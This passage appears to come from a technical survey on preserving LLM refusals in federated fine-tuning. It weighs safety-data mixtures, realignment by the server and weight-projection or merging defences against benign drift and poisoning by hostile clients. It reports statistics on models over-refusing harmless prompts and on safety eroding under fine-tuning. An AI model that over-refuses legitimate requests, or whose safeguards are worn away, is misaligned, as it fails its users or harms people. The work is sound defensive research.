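In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), training on refusals alone made three of five models refuse over 80% of harmless prompts within 10 steps, and the other two within 30. Adding helpful answers fixed much of the problem, but the right mixture depended on the model. With 5% refusals in the training data, the ALLaM model refused 92.4% of harmful prompts and 17.7% of harmless ones, while the Fanar model refused 79.0% and 8.6%. If a server prescribes 3% refusals for every model, that share may therefore suit some models and not others.

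The other data in the mixture also matter. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes the safety training of a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. When the developers added refusals without adding general examples, the general examples fell from about 49% to 10.6% of the mixture, and over-refusal nearly doubled. In a separate scan, raising their share from 10% to 50% reduced over-refusal from 32.4% to 5.9%, or from 11 to 2 refusals on a test of only 34 prompts.

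If a client adds 3% safety data, the other 97% is still ordinary data, which should prevent the kind of collapse that refusal-only training causes. But hospital notes with labelled drugs do not teach a model to answer a worried patient who asks about an overdose. The hospitals would do well to add both refusals and some harmless questions that sound dangerous, paired with helpful answers.

More safety data does not always make a model safer. Fang and colleagues found that a 10% share of safety data was usually best, and that harmful answers often became more common again as the share rose towards 30%. For Llama3 trained on maths, the rate of harmful answers on one test rose from 0.9% to 8.1%. They kept the total number of examples fixed, so a larger share of safety data also meant fewer task examples.

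Some methods avoid most over-refusal by using no safety data. Alssum and colleagues trained a model on maths with 10% harmful examples while preserving its last internal state. The model refused 3.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 14.4% under their replay method. However, when the harmful share increased to 20%, the attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 55.6%, so preserving the internal state would suit clients that are confident their data are clean.

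### Fifteen safety examples per client

Suppose each of ten clients holds 500 examples, 15 of which are safety data. The server could give every client the same 15, give each a different 15, or keep all 150. No published experiment compares these options. The table shows what each would mean in the chat-log setup of Ye and colleagues, where the clients together process 48,000 examples.

| | Same 15 for all | Different 15 for each | All 150 at the server |
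|---|---|---|---|
| Different safety examples | 15 | 150 | 150 |
| Safety share of each client's data | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Times clients process each safety example | 96 | 9.6 | 0 |
| Effect of one client declining | no example lost | 15 examples lost | none |

Giving each client 15 different safety examples looks best if clients cooperate. The clients process 1,440 safety examples under either of the first two options, but if they all use the same 15, the model trains on each one 96 times. It could memorize those requests without learning to refuse others. Any quirk in the 15, such as a fixed opening phrase or a missing topic, would also become part of the drift that all clients share, which averaging does not reduce.

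The main advantage of 150 examples over 15 is that they cover more kinds of harm. BeaverTails sorts harm into 14 categories. If the server drew examples at random and each category were equally common, a set of 15 would have a (13/14)¹⁵, or about 33%, chance of missing any given category, and would miss between four and five categories on average. With 150 examples, the chance of missing a given category falls to about 1 in 70,000. The server could choose the 15 to cover every category, but all but one category would then have a single example.

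In one round, however, only three clients take part, so the model trains on at most 45 different safety examples before the next averaging step. Clients could swap sets between rounds to spread the examples more evenly. The server could also send all 150 examples to every client, but they would make up 23% of a client's data and risk over-refusal unless the client used only a few of them in each round.

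If the server keeps the safety examples and uses them to correct the averaged model, the clients don't need to cooperate. But until that correction, nothing would preserve the models' refusals while the clients train them.

If clients differ in size, the number of safety examples each one adds should grow with its dataset instead of staying fixed at 15. The three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 notes would need 30, 90 and 180 safety examples to reach 3% each. If each added just 15, the overall share would be about 0.45%, and the largest hospital, whose update counts most, would have the lowest share.

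### When clients decline

A client may have good reasons to leave out the safety data. Refusals could make its product worse, particularly if it joined the federation because the original model refused too much. It also receives the averaged model either way, so it benefits from other clients' safety data without adding any. Some clients will forget to add the data or will run old software.

The server cannot check whether clients have filtered their data or added safety examples, because it never sees the training data. Building the safety data and the filter into the training software would prevent most accidental omissions, but a client that controls its own device can remove both. A signed promise or a reported count of safety examples would be equally hard to verify.

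Adding safety data should still limit the drift if a few clients decline to do it. If three of ten equally large clients decline, the overall share of safety data falls from 3% to 2.1%. The other seven could restore it by using 4.3% each. In the earlier drift example, safety data undid 5% of the accumulated drift per round, and the drift levelled off at 0.4. If that percentage is proportional to the share of safety data, it falls to 3.5% when three clients decline, and the drift levels off at 0.02 / 0.035 = 0.57. If half decline, the drift levels off at 0.8.

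The losses are more uneven when clients differ in size or when few take part at a time. If the hospital with 60% of the notes declines, the overall share drops to 1.2%. If three of ten clients are chosen at random per round, the chance that a round contains no safety data is 1 in 120 when three clients decline and 35 in 120, or 29%, when seven do. The server could compensate by asking for slightly more safety data than it needs, say 4%, provided that the combined model does not start refusing harmless requests when every client complies.

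## Can the server restore safety by further training?

The server can probably restore most of a model's refusals by training the aggregated model on safety data of its own. Three federated studies have tried this, and all found large safety gains on direct harmful requests with at least one kind of safety data. It is less clear how much of the clients' training survives, or how long the refusals last once the clients resume training.

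Researchers call this further training realignment. The server needs only the aggregated model, so it can realign the model even under secure aggregation, and it does not need to know which clients caused the damage. Unlike the on-device filter of Zhu and colleagues, realignment also works when clients forget or decline to take part.

### A thousand examples after the last round

Ye and colleagues realigned their chat-log models once, after the hundredth round. The server trained the final aggregated adapter for 500 more steps on 1,000 examples. Some paired harmful requests with safe answers, and others paired ordinary requests with helpful answers to keep the model useful. If the server used batches of 16, as the clients did, it went through the data eight times.

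The team compared three sources of examples, which they call levels. At level 1, the server samples them from existing datasets. At level 2, another language model (here Mistral-7B-Instruct) writes them. At level 3, the aggregated model writes its own.

The writing process is the same at levels 2 and 3. The server asks the model to write questions that a malicious user might ask, ten at a time. It then gives each question back to the model with a note that the question is dangerous and needs a safe response. Each training example contains that response and the question without the note, so the model learns to answer safely without a reminder. For the ordinary examples, the server asks the model for everyday questions, such as how to convert 200 dollars to euros, and collects its normal answers.

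The table shows the results for the WildChat run in which all ten clients were benign.

| Realignment data | Rule-based score | MD-Judge score | Helpfulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.04 | 43.27 | 4.75 |
| Level 1, existing datasets | 76.35 | 41.35 | 4.89 |
| Level 2, another model | 82.31 | 74.62 | 4.24 |
| Level 3, the model itself | 88.08 | 69.62 | 4.65 |

At levels 2 and 3, the MD-Judge score rose by 31 and 26 points, far more than the six-point spread among the near-identical benign runs. The phrase match rose by only three points at level 2, so a server operator who relied on it would have concluded that the training had almost no effect. Many of the new responses may be refusals that don't contain a stock phrase. For example, one sample response in the paper begins with an explanation that hacking into a phone is illegal.

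Helpfulness changed little. The seven benign WildChat models without realignment scored between 4.36 and 4.75, so level 3 falls within the normal range and level 2 just below it. However, the helpfulness test consists of 80 ordinary questions, and a model could do well on it while refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Three hostile clients had reduced a WildChat model's MD-Judge score to 12.31, and Level 2 raised it to 82.12. Oddly, this was higher than the less damaged model's final score. The most likely explanation is that the final score depends mostly on the realignment data, and that a single run can be off by several points.

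The quality of the data at level 3 seems to depend on the state of the model that writes it. When hostile clients had damaged the WildChat models, level 3 brought them only to 57.69 and 62.12, compared with 69.62 in the all-benign run. A server that starts from an instruct model could avoid this problem by having the model write the safety data before the first round, while it still refuses harmful requests.

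These runs started from the base model Llama2-7B, so the extra training partly taught refusals that the model had never learned. An instruct model may need much less. In Guo and colleagues' centralised experiments, 50 safety examples, or about 35 training steps, repaired an instruct model after fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples.

### Why did the existing data not help?

The two-point fall at level 1 is small enough to be chance, so the existing data probably had no effect on safety. Ye and colleagues do not explain the result or name the datasets they sampled from. In models that hostile clients had damaged, however, level 1 raised MD-Judge scores by 5 to 23 points, though never above 44.23.

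One possible explanation for all these results is that many of the dataset's own answers to harmful requests are unsafe. If MD-Judge would rate only 45% of those answers as safe, training on them should improve a model that scores 12 but not one that scores 43. Public datasets such as BeaverTails can have this weakness. A server can check for it before training by running a judge model on the answers.

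The mixture may also have contained too few harmful requests, or too few kinds. In centralised experiments for *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) realigned models with samples from two public preference datasets, safe-rlhf and hh-rlhf. The safe-rlhf sample worked better, they suggest, because it was larger and covered a wider range of harms. At levels 2 and 3, by contrast, the server can keep requesting new questions until it has enough.

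### Constitutional AI after every round

Noh and Baek realigned the model after every round with constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which a model revises its own answers according to written principles. Their version has five steps:

1. The model answers a question that tends to provoke harmful responses.
2. A second prompt asks the model to criticise that answer in light of the principles, one of which is to avoid harmful responses.
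3. A third prompt asks it to rewrite the answer using the criticism.
4. The server fine-tunes the model to give the rewritten answer to the original question.
5. The server trains the model to prefer the rewritten answer to the original one, with the same kind of preference loss that FedDetox uses.

In the earlier example, a chatbot recommends a company's shares without mentioning any risk. The criticism might be that the answer leaves out the risks, and the rewritten answer would then describe them. The method therefore trains the model to give better answers as well as to refuse, which could help limit over-refusal.

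In each round, five of the 20 clients trained for 25 steps on data that were 30% harmful, and the server then trained the aggregated adapter for 50 steps before sending it out. In some runs, the clients also filtered their data with the tuned version of Llama Guard 3. The table gives results for two ways of combining updates, FedAvg first and SCAFFOLD second. In the middle test, the model had to choose the safer of two answers to each of 438 questions.

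| Method | AdvBench, rule-based score | Safer answer chosen | Helpfulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 99.6 | 60.0% | 6.8 |
| Federated training only | 72.5 / 72.7 | 49.3% / 49.5% | 2.7 / 2.9 |
| With client filter | 81.2 / 78.8 | 51.8% / 54.6% | 2.4 / 2.7 |
| With constitutional AI | 96.2 / 96.5 | 57.3% / 62.6% | 5.8 / 5.9 |
| With both | 96.3 / 97.1 | 63.7% / 63.9% | 6.1 / 5.8 |

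Constitutional AI recovered about 24 of the 27 points that the model had lost on AdvBench, while the filter recovered only six to nine. Even after tuning, the filter would have let through about 1,600 of the 6,000 harmful examples in the federation. Only 56.7% of the examples it flagged were harmful, so the clients would also have discarded about 3,400 of their 14,000 acceptable ones. The remaining data would still have been about 13% harmful.

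With constitutional AI in place, the filter raised the AdvBench score by less than one point under either method. The largest gain, from 57.3% to 63.7% on choosing the safer answer, is barely larger than random variation would produce with 438 questions. Guessing would score 50% on that test, so even the starting model was not very good at it.

The server's safety data came from SQuARe, the same collection of sensitive questions and answers that supplied the clients' data. This gave the server an unrealistic advantage, because the operator of a real server would not know so precisely what kind of harmful text the clients had overlooked. But AdvBench is a separate test, so the model must have learned something that carries over to other kinds of request.

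More seriously, Noh and Baek did not measure any skill that the clients wanted the model to learn. The untrained model scored better than every trained one on AdvBench and on helpfulness. The server may therefore have repaired the model's safety mainly by undoing the clients' training, especially if the starting model wrote the revised answers. Helpfulness recovered from 2.7 to 5.8, which is consistent with this explanation. Such a repair would be useless to a hospital federation if the model also lost the ability to label drugs and diagnoses.

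Running constitutional AI every round also takes a long time. One pass through the server's 20,000 examples took about 80 minutes on four A100 graphics cards, which would add up to 67 hours over 50 rounds. Noh and Baek cut this to 3.2 minutes per round by stopping after 50 steps. That still added 160 minutes to federated training that took 140 minutes under FedAvg and 230 under SCAFFOLD. They did not run the full version, so it is unknown how much safety is lost by stopping early.

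### What does realignment cost in task accuracy?

In the 2024 exam-question federations, Li and colleagues found that realignment after training cut harmful answers to below 10% but markedly lowered task accuracy. More recent results suggest that the loss of accuracy can be much smaller, although most come from centralised training.

Guo and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen models on three sets of general questions before and after repairing them with 50 safety examples. When the preceding Alpaca training had used LoRA, the scores changed by between −0.7 and +2.0 points. When that training had changed all the weights, the repair was less reliable. In the two models with the most safety training, accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell by 10.6 and 13.0 points. These results favour LoRA, which most federations use. However, the tests measured general knowledge, and the model might more easily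 lose a specialised skill that clients had just taught it.

The programming run of Ye and colleagues offers some evidence on whether realignment harms a specialised skill. Seven clients held a mixture of conversations and code, and three were hostile. Realignment with data from another model raised the MD-Judge score from 7.50 to 87.88, and the share of programming problems solved rose from 14.63% to 17.68% (from 24 to 29 of 164). An all-benign federation without realignment solved 17.07% (28 problems). There is no sign that realignment reduced programming skill, but the model had little to lose because it solved so few problems beforehand.

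The training method also affects how much general ability the model loses. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang and colleagues compared six methods for repairing models that they had deliberately made unsafe. Preference training of the kind used in step 5 of constitutional AI generally restored the most safety but reduced general ability the most. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became noticeably less capable, while Google's Gemma 2 stayed stable. An operator therefore has to measure this loss on the model it uses.

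*SafeGene* (2026) uses fewer resources, with a safety adapter that can be reused across many fine-tuned models. Across five model families, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate from 32.2% to 39.9%. The adapter lowered it to 28.4%, below the original rate, but the models still answered over a quarter of the harmful requests. Task accuracy barely changed, from 90.06% to 90.12%. However, *TRACE* (2026) finds a trade-off between safety and usefulness among methods that repair a model by merging or editing its weights.

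So a large loss of accuracy does not seem inevitable. But nobody has yet reported both the refusals and the task accuracy of an instruct model that was realigned after benign clients trained it on a specialised task.

### Once at the end or after every round?

Realigning once takes much less training than realigning every round. Ye and colleagues' server, which realigned once, took 500 extra steps in total, while Noh and Baek's, which realigned every round, took 2,500, twice as many as the clients took in sequence. But a server that realigns every round never has to correct much drift at once.

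The earlier drift example shows the difference. Suppose the clients add s = 0.02 of unsafe drift per round, and each realignment removes a fraction q of the accumulated drift. After a round that starts with drift D, the remaining drift is

D_new = (1 − q)(D + s)

This levels off at s(1 − q)/q. If q is 20%, the drift settles at 0.02 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 0.08. Without realignment, it would reach 2.0 after 100 rounds, and a single realignment at the end would have to remove 96% of it to bring it down to 0.08.

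The same arithmetic applies to what the clients want the model to learn. Suppose they add one unit of useful learning per round, and each round's realignment erases 1% of the total. After 100 rounds, about 63 units remain. A single longer realignment at the end that erases 10% would leave 90. These percentages are illustrative, and clients might relearn part of what the server erased, but the small losses from frequent realignment could add up.

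The best schedule also depends on who uses the model during training. If ten hospitals start using the model only after the last round, a temporary loss of safety does little harm. But a phone assistant that switches to the new model after every round exposes its users to each unsafe version. Realigning every round protects those users only if their phones run the model the server sent out, because a phone's local training changes the model again after the repair.

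Zhang and colleagues found that further safety training sometimes made Gemma 2 models give more harmful answers when they had kept most of their refusals. A sensible compromise would therefore be to test the aggregated model regularly, realign it when its refusals weaken, and test it again after the last round. No published experiment compares these schedules in the same federation.

### Do the restored refusals last?

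Noh and Baek's results do not show whether refusals survive the next round of client training, because the server repaired the model at the end of every round and the published scores describe only the final model. A simple test would be to give the model the AdvBench prompts after the clients' updates are averaged but before the server realigns it. A score still about 96 would mean the refusals had survived the round, while a drop to 75 would mean the server was repairing the same damage every time.

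The closest evidence comes from centralised training. Guo and colleagues gave instruct models extra safety training, then used LoRA to train them on harmless Alpaca examples. Training on 100 examples took about 20 steps, slightly fewer than each client ran per round in Noh and Baek's experiment. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Before Alpaca | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
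|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, about 10,000 extra | 0% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, about 10,000 extra | 0% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

The released Llama model and all three Qwen models kept nearly all their refusals through the short training, but the two Llama models with extra safety training lost some. With 256 extra safety examples, both Llama and Qwen had perfect safety scores at first, but after 5,000 Alpaca examples they were less safe than the versions without extra safety training. The reason is unclear, and each figure averages only two runs. Still, a perfect score right after realignment is poor evidence that the model will stay safe. This test also used a learning rate four times the initial rate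 in the chat-log federations, so refusals might last longer in those federations.

Repeated repairs may become less effective too. Zhang and colleagues put Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through five cycles of harmful training and realignment. The model tended to give more harmful answers after each repair than after the previous one, and its general ability declined modestly. Harmless client data should do less damage per cycle, but a federation could go through far more than five cycles.

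Realignment might also protect only against requests that resemble the safety data. The federated results are encouraging on this point, since Noh and Baek trained on sensitive questions and tested on AdvBench's commands. Ye and colleagues' test is less demanding, because a model asked to list dangerous questions will probably cover many of the same topics as AdvBench. Neither team tested the realigned models on jailbreaks.

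Zhang and colleagues looked at coverage more closely, using 1,900 unsafe questions in ten categories. They removed questions that closely resembled the training data. Which categories remained weakest after realignment depended mainly on the realignment dataset, and much less on the model or the training method. A hospital federation that realigned its model with questions about hacking and bombs could therefore leave it too likely to explain how to misuse a prescription drug. Its safety data should include such medical requests.

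## Can the server protect safety by constraining the combined weights?

A server can edit the aggregated model's weights directly to undo part of what the clients' training changed, instead of training the model on safety data. Several methods do this for centralised fine-tuning. In their developers' own tests, the better ones bring harmful answers close to the starting model's level with little loss of task accuracy. No published study seems to have tried any of them in a federation, but a server could use some of them without help from the clients. They probably work mainly because refusals are fragile and partly reversing the training restores them, rather than because safety occupies its own part of the weights.

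### Projecting the update onto a safety subspace

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from the difference between an instruct model and its base model. For each layer, they compute

V = W_instruct − W_base

V contains everything that instruction tuning and safety training changed in that layer. The team treats the directions in which V changes the layer's output as a "safety subspace". The matrix that projects an update onto it is

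Ĉ = V (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ

Fine-tuning with LoRA then produces an update ΔW = BA. SafeLoRA measures how closely the update resembles its own projection:

similarity = ⟨ΔW, ĈΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖ĈΔW‖)

This is the cosine similarity, where the angle brackets mean multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and summing the results. The projected update replaces the original only in layers where the similarity falls below a threshold τ.

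By default, the team replaces Ĉ with C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖, which is about 250 times faster to compute. The two formulas behave quite differently, because Ĉ is the identity matrix and changes nothing if V is square and has an inverse. The matrices the team adapted in Llama-2-7B-Chat are square, so Ĉ should have an effect there only if V has no inverse or rounding errors alter the result.

The faster formula is not a true projection, because it also rescales the update. If V acts in two directions, with strengths 0.2 and 0.1, then ‖V‖ is about 0.22, and C keeps 0.2² / 0.22, or 18%, of the update in the first direction and 4% in the second. SafeLoRA may therefore protect refusals largely by shrinking updates. One result fits this explanation. After training a model on 100 harmful examples, the team applied C to every adapted layer, and the model then had the same attack success rate as before training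 (3.03%) and nearly the same score for general ability (6.34, compared with 6.31).

The table shows the results of training on harmless data. The attack success rate is the share of 330 harmful prompts to which the model responded without a refusal phrase.

| Model and data | Measure | Before training | LoRA | SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, dialogue summaries | attack success | 3.0% | 9.7% | 3.9% |
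| | summary quality | 34.0% | 49.6% | 51.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, dialogue summaries | attack success | 6.4% | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| | summary quality | 28.7% | 49.0% | 47.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | attack success | 3.0% | 86.7% | 6.7% |
| | general ability (out of 10) | 6.3 | 5.1 | 5.6 |

The first result is the most encouraging for a federation with a specialised task, because changing about 11% of the adapted layers restored nearly all the lost refusals and the model kept its new skill. Llama 3 had lost little safety, and SafeLoRA improved its result by one answer.

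The Alpaca result is less dramatic than it looks. The team trained the model for about 50,000 steps (five epochs with batches of five). GPT-4 rated the resulting answers only 2.25 on average for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, so many of the answers without a refusal phrase cannot have been very harmful.

Other teams have had less success with SafeLoRA. When Li, Si and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca in *SaLoRA*, SafeLoRA reduced harmful answers only from 23.7% to 15.7%. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), training on harmless maths problems raised harmful answers from 2.4% to 8.8%. SafeLoRA did not help, and its safety and accuracy scores were identical to plain LoRA's, presumably because no layer fell below the threshold. A model can also score as safer because it has learned less, so *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned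 LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* compares SafeLoRA with plain LoRA at equal capability.

### Merging with the original model

If shrinking the update is what helps, a server can do that without a safety subspace. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, average the weights before and after fine-tuning:

θ_merged = (1 − λ) θ_before + λ θ_after

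λ sets how much of the fine-tuning the model keeps, from none at λ = 0 to all of it at λ = 1. The team fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-It and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on four harmless tasks: reasoning, answering patients' questions, programming and calling software tools. They chose λ by task performance on held-out examples, so they needed no safety data.

Fine-tuning weakened refusals in every combination of model and task. Merging often brought the attack success rate on AdvBench close to its original level while maintaining or improving task performance. It also restored much of the Llama model's lost ability to follow instructions. The Llama and Qwen models lost the most safety after training on reasoning and on patient-doctor conversations. The result for patient-doctor conversations supports the earlier suspicion that a hospital federation would lose more safety by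 training a model to answer patients than by training it on exam questions.

A server can merge an adapter by multiplying B by λ and leaving A unchanged. Multiplying both matrices by 0.7 would shrink the update, which is their product, to 49% of its original size.

Merging shrinks useful learning and unsafe drift by the same proportion, so it helps only if refusals recover before the new skill disappears. For the same reason, merging after every round is a poor choice. In the earlier drift example, doing so with λ = 0.9 would hold the drift at 0.02 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 0.18 instead of letting it reach 2.0. But if the clients add one unit of useful learning per round, the learning would level off at 9 units instead of reaching 100. The server could avoid this by continuing to train the unmerged model and giving users a merged copy.

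### Merging only some layers

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, combine the two ideas. They find suspicious layers with SafeLoRA's similarity test, then mix each one with the same layer of a second adapter, which they have trained on safety data:

ΔW_merged = α ΔW_task + (1 − α) ΔW_safe

The safety adapter does not depend on the task, so a server could train it once, before the first round. The team trained versions of it on 100 to 2,500 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' safety data and kept the one that led to the fewest harmful answers.

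They fine-tuned four instruct models on grade-school maths and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. For the PubMedQA runs, the table shows task accuracy, then the share of harmful requests in the DirectHarm test that got an unsafe answer.

| Model | Before training | LoRA | SafeLoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 55.2 / 5.0 | 72.6 / 12.5 | 71.4 / 10.7 | 72.2 / 8.1 |
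| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 74.4 / 11.3 | 78.8 / 23.5 | 78.3 / 16.7 | 79.0 / 9.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 73.6 / 18.2 | 79.6 / 26.0 | 82.8 / 19.5 | 80.3 / 8.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.2 / 14.2 | 78.8 / 20.2 | 79.1 / 17.1 | 79.5 / 11.1 |

SafeMERGE preserved medical accuracy and made three of the models safer than they had been before fine-tuning. The results for maths followed the same pattern. Merging with the original model cannot explain that improvement, so part of it must come from the safety adapter, which makes SafeMERGE a form of realignment that takes little compute. The team's checks of general ability would not show whether the models had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

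The choice of layers strongly affects how well the model performs the clients' task. When the team picked layers by how far their weights had moved instead of by direction, the Llama-3.1 model's maths accuracy fell to 42.1%, compared with 73.8% before training. An operator who merges selected layers should therefore test the model's performance on the clients' task as well as its refusals.

### Before or after averaging?

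In a federation, the server could edit the average of the clients' updates, or each client could edit its own update before sending it. For a fixed projection P, the order makes no difference. If client k holds a share p_k of the data and returns the update Δ_k, then

P(p₁Δ₁ + … + p_mΔ_m) = p₁PΔ₁ + … + p_mPΔ_m

P is linear, so the server needs only the combined update and can apply P even under secure aggregation. The same holds for merging with the original model, because multiplying by λ is also linear.

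This still holds when the server averages the adapter matrices separately. SafeLoRA multiplies the update on the left by a projection matrix P, so P(BA) = (PB)A, and projecting the average B gives the same result as averaging the projected Bs. But the product of the averaged matrices still differs from the true average update. *Beyond Factor Aggregation* (2026) proposes a compact representation that equals the projection of the true average onto a subspace shared by the clients. It uses that subspace to improve accuracy, but a safety method might use the same technique.

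A similarity threshold does make the order matter. Suppose the safety subspace is the horizontal axis, the threshold is 0.6, and two equally large clients each return an update of the form (x, y) for one layer. An update's projection is (x, 0), and the similarity between the two is |x| / √(x² + y²).

| Clients' updates | Each client applies the rule, then the server averages | The server averages, then applies the rule |
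|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) and (1, 3) | (2.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 3) |
| (4, 3) and (−3, 3) | (0.5, 3) | (0.5, 0) |

In the first row, the update (4, 3) has a similarity of 0.8 and passes, while (1, 3) has a similarity of 0.32 and becomes (1, 0). But the average of the two original updates, (2.5, 3), has a similarity of 0.64, so the server does not change it. In the second row, both clients' updates pass, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.71, but their horizontal parts mostly cancel in the average. The average has a similarity of only 0.16, so the server removes its vertical part.

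The second row is closer to the drift model, in which averaging shrinks the differences between the clients' updates and makes the drift they share easier to see. If that drift lies outside the safety subspace, the server has a better chance of detecting it than any single client. The server should test the total change since the first round rather than each round's update, because the shared drift stands out only after many rounds. The best threshold for this test would probably differ from the one for centralised training.

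Among federated defences, the one Ma and colleagues built against hostile clients is the most similar to these methods. It reduces the influence of suspicious parts of each client's adapter, so it requires access to each individual update and cannot work under secure aggregation.

### Constraining the clients' training

Some methods prevent unsafe changes during training, which gives the model a chance to learn its task in another way. Li and colleagues' method, SaLoRA, uses about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses. For each layer, they collect the outputs WX that these texts produce and find the 32 strongest directions among them, which form the columns of a matrix U. Training then uses

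output = W′x + (I − UUᵀ)BAx

where W′ is the original weight matrix, adjusted so that the model behaves as before when training starts. The term I − UUᵀ removes anything the adapter would add along those 32 directions.

Zhang and colleagues' method, GuardSpace, protects a layer's inputs instead of its outputs. It collects the internal states X that enter the layer when the model processes harmful prompts, and builds a projection P with PX = 0. The layer computes W′x + BAPx, so the adapter has no effect on those states, whatever values B and A take during training. If every harmful prompt produced the state (1, 0), P would turn (1, 0) into (0, 0) and leave (0, 1) unchanged.

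Such a P exists only if the harmful prompts leave some directions unused (a null space). The team used 520 prompts. At ten tokens each, these would produce 5,200 states, more than the 4,096 dimensions of a typical layer in Llama-2-7B. An exact null space may then not exist, and the method would have to treat directions that harmful prompts use only slightly as unused.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, use a penalty in place of a hard limit. They take the same difference between instruct and base weights as SafeLoRA and add a term to the training loss:

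loss = task loss + μ ‖(I − Ĉ)ΔW‖²

This makes changes outside the safety subspace costly but still possible. A large enough gain on the task can outweigh the penalty.

Most experiments with AsFT and GuardSpace mix harmful examples into the training data. The table below gives only the results for harmless data, all with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Method and task | Harmful answers before training | Harmful answers, LoRA → method | Task accuracy, LoRA → method |
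|---|---|---|---|
| SaLoRA, commonsense questions | 0.0% | 7.8% → 0.0% | 59.2% → 62.9% |
| AsFT, sorting news by topic | 2.4% | 2.4% → 1.6% | 82.9% → 83.0% |
| AsFT, maths | 2.4% | 8.8% → 2.4% | 24.6% → 23.2% |
| GuardSpace, maths | 2.4% | 8.8% → 2.8% | 24.6% → 26.0% |

All three methods preserved most refusals without a large loss of accuracy. SaLoRA also worked on Alpaca, a more damaging dataset, where it reduced harmful answers after training from 23.7% to 3.5%. But Li and colleagues took the prompts for building SaLoRA and those for testing it from the same collection, AdvBench, so it might protect less well against other kinds of request.

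In a federation, the clients would have to build these constraints into their own training, and the server could not easily tell whether they had done so. SaLoRA also sets the adapter's starting values from the training data, and without this step it did worse than plain LoRA on the commonsense tasks. Clients with different data would then start from different adapters, which can make averaging fail. The server could instead compute one set of starting values from public examples. GuardSpace sets its starting values from the original weights and harmful prompts alone, so every client could begin from the same adapter.

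Sending clients a common constraint is at least practical. In *What Should Federated LoRA Share?* (2026), the server estimates a shared subspace and the clients train with a penalty for leaving it, though the method is meant to improve accuracy and the clients don't share their adapters. A server could also apply SaLoRA's or GuardSpace's projection to the average after ordinary training, since both projections are linear. This is untested, and it would remove whatever the clients had learned in the forbidden directions.

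The methods also differ in what the server must have.

| Method | Models and data needed | Can the server use it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Merging with the original | starting model | yes |
| SafeLoRA | base and instruct models | yes |
| SafeMERGE | base and instruct models, safety data | yes |
| SaLoRA | instruct model, harmful prompts with safe responses | only in an untested form |
| GuardSpace | instruct model, harmful prompts | only in an untested form |
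| AsFT | base and instruct models | no |

Some developers release an instruct model without its base model. Hsu and colleagues found that the base model could be replaced with an instruct model that had lost its refusals through training on a few harmful examples, with very similar results. The operator would have to create this unsafe model and keep it secure. A base model is also less useful if it is already safe. One recent Qwen base model, for instance, presumably learned much of its safety in pretraining, so subtracting its weights from the instruct model's would leave out the safety learned at that stage.

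### Is safety a separate part of the weights?

SafeLoRA and AsFT assume that the directions of V have a special connection to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights. They trained each model separately on maths problems and on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay in the strongest directions of V. This retained about the same share of both updates, and it preserved more of both the maths skill and the harmfulness than keeping random directions did. Any change in the strongest directions seems to have a large effect.

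The team then trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples and removed the strongest directions from the update. This reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions did, but it reduced maths ability faster. Subspaces from dedicated safety training were no more specific to safety than those from general instruct training.

Yang and colleagues' evidence for a special direction is weaker. They report a cosine similarity of about 0.0006 between harmful updates and V, compared with 0.008 for random directions. Both figures are practically zero, as expected for almost any two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions. Useful updates could easily have near-zero similarity to V too.

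Some evidence suggests that safety can be kept separate in the weights if developers train it that way. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that safety training with LoRA produces changes almost perpendicular to the model's main directions, with similarities usually below 0.1, whereas training all the weights gives similarities above 0.4. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) also finds that safety training on all the weights spreads the changes over many directions, although a small adapter can teach refusals just as well. *LSSF*, by Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, bases another repair method on the idea that safety information takes up few directions. This idea may hold for a server's own safety adapter, but it is less likely to hold for a released instruct model whose developer trained all the weights.

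SafeLoRA may have restored refusals without harming the summaries because refusals are more fragile than most other abilities, as Kim and colleagues' noise experiment suggests. If so, reversing a small part of the update can bring refusals back while preserving most of the new skill, even when both depend on the same directions. This would also explain why plain merging works.

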